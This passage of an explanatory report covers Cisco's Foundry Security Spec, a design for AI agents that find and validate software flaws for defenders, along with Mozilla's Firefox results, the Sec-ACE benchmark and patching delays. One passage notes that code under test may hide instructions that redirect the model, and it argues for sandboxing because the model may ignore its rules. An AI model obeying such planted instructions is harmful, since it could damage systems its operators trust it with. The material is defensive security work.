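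The reply applies better to skilled attackers than to beginners, who may not know what to look for or how to use it. Cisco, Santos's employer, warns in *Shields up* that AI models let attackers "act above their sophistication level", and a course that requires no penetration-testing experience could in principle do the same. Still, a criminal in a hurry would probably download a finished framework instead of taking a course on building one. None of the six frameworks the NCSC named in November was Santos's.

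Tessl's scores give a rough measure of how much the skills add to what a model can already do. Tessl scored agents on three tasks for each of 12 skills, apparently with and without the skill. The improvement ranged from 4 to 63 per cent, with a median of 24 per cent, and was largest for the stage after a break-in. Tessl's listing doesn't describe the tasks, so the scores may partly reflect how well the agents followed Santos's rules about permission and evidence.

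## The Foundry Security Spec: agents that find flaws for defenders

Cisco released the Foundry Security Spec in May 2026 for organisations that want to find flaws in software they own or have permission to test. Santos wrote the announcement, Cisco's *An Open Specification for Agentic Security Evaluation*. He thinks every security team with access to a leading model has tried giving it a code repository and telling it to "find the bugs". The output mixes real insights with invented flaws, so the team has to check each one. The team also can't tell what the model missed, so a short list of flaws could mean that the code is sound or that the model examined little of it.

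Santos's answer is a better harness, the software that assigns a model's tasks, limits its actions and checks its output. The LangGraph agents in the 2026 book already have a simple one. Foundry describes a larger system in which some agents look for flaws and others check the findings.

### Roles and principles

The specification has two main documents. One sets out eight core roles, five extension roles and about 130 requirements, each with a reason. Santos's announcement names the core roles without describing each job. The trade publication Techzine explains some of them, and the names suggest the rest:

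- **Orchestrator:** assigns work to the other agents and applies the limits on the evaluation.
- **Indexer:** probably catalogues the code so that other agents can look things up.
- **Cartographer:** probably maps how the parts of the software connect and where outside data enters.
- **Detector:** searches the code for flaws.
- **Triager:** sorts the suspected flaws and gives each a verdict.
- **Validator:** tests whether a flaw is real.
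- **Coverage-Guide:** tracks which code the agents have examined and what remains.
- **Reporter:** publishes the findings.

The other document, the "constitution", contains eleven principles that builders of the system should not break. Santos writes that each came from a failure in Cisco's own system. The constitution describes each failure beside its principle, so an engineer who wants to relax a rule for convenience first reads what happened without it.

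An outside developer, jankneumann (2026), adapts Foundry for a project called Sentinel in *plan(seed-sentinel-security-eval): seed Cisco foundry-security-spec as Sentinel capability*. One Foundry principle calls for reproducible results from a single AI provider, because models from different companies may use different standards. One might rate as "severe" what another rates as "moderate", and mixing their answers would make two evaluations hard to compare. jankneumann wanted to use several providers anyway and recorded this as a deviation. Sentinel would adjust the models' scales to a common reference before combining their verdicts, and would send disagreements to a person.

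Another principle is that people see a finding only after it has received a verdict. A third rule, for safety, is that the surrounding system should stop the model when it tries to do the wrong thing, which Santos assumes will happen at some point. As with scope, an instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it, and the code under test may hide a contrary instruction. If the model runs in a sandbox with no connection to the company's live systems, it can't damage them even if it ignores every instruction.

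### From suspicion to published finding

Suppose a company uses such a system on the software for a home router. The Detector reports a candidate flaw in a function that changes the administrator's password, apparently without checking who sent the request.

The Triager then reads the surrounding code. In jankneumann's plan, which cites Cisco's requirements for this step, the Triager can choose from five verdicts: true positive, false positive, needs review, not applicable, or code quality. Code quality is for real defects that don't endanger security, such as the 36 harmless bugs that Anthropic's scanning service reported to curl as vulnerabilities. People see only the true positives and the cases that need review.

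The Triager finds no login check anywhere on the path to the function, so it labels the finding a "true positive". Once the evidence passes a three-part test, the finding counts as confirmed. The system also gives it a fingerprint based on the structure of the code, which should let a later scan recognise the flaw even if an engineer has since added lines above it.

The Validator now runs the router's software in isolation and tries to change the password without logging in. It succeeds and marks the flaw as exploited, a label only it may apply. This stage is optional in the plan, so a published finding may be based only on reading the code. The Reporter then publishes the flaw with its severity, type and a record of how each agent reached its conclusion.

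Anthropic's Claude wrote the text of jankneumann's plan, and OpenAI's Codex found a flaw in it. Under the plan, a finding had to be confirmed before it was published, but only true positives could be confirmed. Findings marked "needs review" would therefore never have reached the people who were supposed to review them. A team that built the system from that text could have lost its most uncertain findings without noticing.

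### What validation adds

An example with invented numbers shows why a second check matters. A program has 1,000 functions, of which 10 contain a flaw. The Detector catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 990 sound functions, or 99, so only 9 of its 108 reports are right.

| Stage | Real flaws reported | False reports | Reports that are right | Real flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
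| Detector alone | 9 | 99 | 8% | 1 |
| Detector and Validator | 8 | 5 | 62% | 2 |

Because flaws are rare, even a Detector with a modest error rate on sound code produces far more false reports than true ones. The Validator removes 94 of the 99 false reports. At an hour per report, engineers then spend 13 hours on reports instead of 108. But the Validator also rejects one real flaw, which stays in the program. A stricter Validator would save more time and probably miss more flaws, so a team needs to measure both the time saved and the flaws missed.

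### When to stop

A model can keep looking for flaws for as long as someone pays for it. Santos therefore has a Foundry evaluation stop only after it has examined a minimum share of the code (the coverage floor) and the value of its new findings relative to cost has fallen below a set level (the economic yield threshold). The organisation chooses both levels.

For example, a company might let the agents stop only when they have covered at least 95 per cent of the code and are finding less than one confirmed flaw for every $500 spent. If they have examined 60 per cent of the code and found nothing for a while, they must continue, because the rest may be worse. They must also continue if they have reached 96 per cent but are still finding a flaw for every $100. Either condition alone would have ended the search too early in one of these cases.

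Coverage measures where the agents looked, though, and shows little about how well they looked. The Detector in the example above examined all 1,000 functions and still missed a flaw. A company could estimate how much a system misses by planting known flaws in its software or by testing the system on old versions whose flaws are now known.

### Turning flaws into coding rules

Foundry's Detector uses the Project CodeGuard rules, which Cisco first released for AI coding tools. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the original set drew on common industry guidance. A coding assistant can apply the rules when planning a program, writing the code and reviewing the result.

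In a Foundry evaluation, a model checks every function against these rules. Other agents search more freely for flaws that no rule describes. If they confirm one, the system records a gap in the rules, and someone generalises the flaw into a new or revised rule. In the router example, the rule might require a check of the user's identity before any change to an account. The next scan looks for the same mistake throughout the code, and assistants with the updated rules should avoid making it in new code.

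This could be more useful than fixing the router alone, because confirming one flaw helps prevent others in unrelated products. The benefit depends on how well someone writes the rule. A rule that is too narrow catches only the original flaw, and one that is too broad produces false reports in every later scan. A coding assistant may also fail to follow the rule.

### Why Cisco released a specification

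Cisco kept its implementation private. Santos explains that the code depends on Cisco's model gateway, issue tracker and private cloud, so it would run in only one environment. Other teams can use the design by giving the specification to a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, which builds a system to suit their own tools. Santos expects the roles to outlast current models, since any model's findings will need checking.

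The drawback is that outsiders can't run Cisco's system and check its results. Two teams could also build quite different systems from the same spec, because Santos deliberately left many choices open. jankneumann had to settle about 35 of them before building could start.

Santos leaves the final decision on each finding to people and makes the user responsible for ensuring this. That partly protects Cisco, which doesn't control what others build. It also makes practical sense, because the agents can show that a router accepts a password change without a login, but the company has to decide whether to hold back a release, warn customers or accept the risk for a week.

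### Cisco's results

Santos wants Foundry to "help tip the scales in favor of the defenders". The announcement calls the design "battle-tested" but gives no detection or error rates. Cisco published some figures soon after in *8 Years of Security Research in 8 Weeks*. Using Foundry with six leading models, Cisco scanned 1.8 billion lines of code in eight weeks, which it estimates would have taken its researchers eight years. It reports a false positive rate below 3 per cent.

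That rate probably means that fewer than 3 per cent of the reports were wrong, since Cisco contrasts it with older tools that gave one useful finding in 10,000 warnings. In that case, engineers could trust nearly all the reports. If it instead means that the system wrongly flagged 3 per cent of sound code, most reports could still be wrong. The system would then produce about 30 false reports alongside 8 true ones for the invented program above. Cisco's experts helped validate the findings, so the rate reflects the work of both people and agents. Cisco gives no rate for missed flaws, which were half of the problem Santos set out to solve.

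In *From Flashlight to Floodlight*, Cisco later reported 6.7 billion lines of code scanned and 4,000 security fixes, or about one fix for every 1.7 million lines. The fixes are better evidence of benefit than the number of lines scanned, because engineers had to agree that something needed changing.

Repeated scans are also getting cheaper. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reports that in Cisco's tests, its small Antares models scanned 500 repositories in about 15 minutes for less than $1, while GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost more than $100. Cisco offered the two smaller Antares versions only to people it had verified as defenders and kept the strongest for its own products.

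There is little evidence that others use Foundry. Jason Maynard of Cisco notes that Anthropic mentioned it in a report on Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model, for defence. jankneumann's plan divided Sentinel into 19 pieces of work and postponed the five extension roles, but in May it contained no working agents.

### Mozilla's Firefox work

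The best outside evidence comes from Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser. Mozilla built its own harness, so its experience supports the general approach more than Cisco's particular design. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that earlier attempts with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false positives to be practical. This changed with a harness that let the model write and run a test for each suspected bug and dismiss the ones it couldn't reproduce.

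Mozilla first watched the agents work and adjusted their instructions. It then ran many at once on temporary virtual machines, each looking for bugs in one file. Further steps removed duplicates, sorted the bugs and tracked the fixes. These steps had to fit Firefox's code and Mozilla's way of working, which supports Santos's view that a design transfers better than a finished system.

In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of those fixed in Firefox 150 and a few dozen fixed in other releases. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Some of the bugs Mozilla has described from this work were 15 or 20 years old, and others were in code that had already been heavily fuzzed.

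Mozilla rates bugs by symptoms such as memory errors and generally doesn't check whether an attacker could use them, so a high rating doesn't mean that it had a working attack. Firefox also isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs to combine several bugs. The agents often tried one route out of this isolation that human researchers had used before. They failed every time because Mozilla had already changed the design to block that whole class of attack.

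Cisco calls the harness "the engine" and the model "the accelerant", but Mozilla's experience suggests that the model matters about as much. Mozilla fixed 60 to 70 bugs a month in February and March, mostly before the results from Mythos Preview arrived, and 423 in April. The harness was also improving, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. But Mozilla found that a better model improved every stage, from spotting a bug to explaining it.

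### What agents can do by December 2026

Cisco's Sec-ACE benchmark, released on 2 December, tests agents on a wider range of work. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) describes 1,294 tasks of four kinds: capture-the-flag puzzles, breaking into running systems, investigating intrusions and repairing real vulnerabilities. Each agent gets a goal and an isolated workspace, then chooses its own tools. For attacks, a program checks whether the agent obtained a hidden token or reached its objective. Another model judges the repairs. Cisco also reports whether a known attack still works after each repair and whether the software still passes its own tests.

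None of the 28 models on the leaderboard solved more than 79 per cent of the capture-the-flag puzzles, and none led in every kind of task. Ten models have no results for attacks, in eight cases because their providers refused such tasks or don't offer them. Those ten hold seven of the eight best scores for defence, so the attack rankings probably leave out some of the strongest models, and current models may be able to solve more than 79 per cent of the puzzles.

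The refusals may help defenders if criminals can't bypass them, but they also hinder a system like Foundry, whose Validator has to attack a test copy of the software to prove that a flaw is real. Every Sec-ACE task comes with a set objective, so the scores don't measure how many unknown flaws an agent would miss in a large body of code.

### Finding is faster than fixing

Defenders have an advantage because they can scan private code before release, run test copies without fear of detection and send one fix to every customer. But attackers can use similar models and need only one unpatched flaw. Faster discovery therefore helps defenders only if they also install fixes faster.

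Fixes have so far lagged well behind reports. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6 per cent, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Many of the reports were recent, so the share was bound to be low at first. Anthropic follows the convention of withholding details for 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch, to give people time to update.

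Organisations were often slow to fix flaws even before this flood. Maynard cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw and had fully dealt with only 26 per cent of those in CISA's catalogue of flaws under attack. Some systems need a complete restart to install a patch, and others need several rounds of testing first, according to Axios' *Cisco revamps vulnerability disclosures for the AI era* (2026). More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's Firefox effort, and few open-source projects have nearly as many contributors.

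Since July, Cisco has scheduled security releases twice a month, with seven days' notice of the products involved, and has put these fixes ahead of new features. It planned only quarterly releases for its core network operating systems, so customers could wait about three months for a fix if Cisco finds a flaw just after a release, unless the flaw counts as an emergency. Cisco also groups many flaws under a single public identifier and tells customers to install the whole release. This saves work but makes it harder to rank flaws one by one, as the 2025 book recommends.

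Another response is to protect systems before anyone patches them. On 23 November, Cisco and OpenAI launched Shirudo, an open-source project that protects running Linux systems without a restart while staff roll out the permanent fix (Cisco, 2026).
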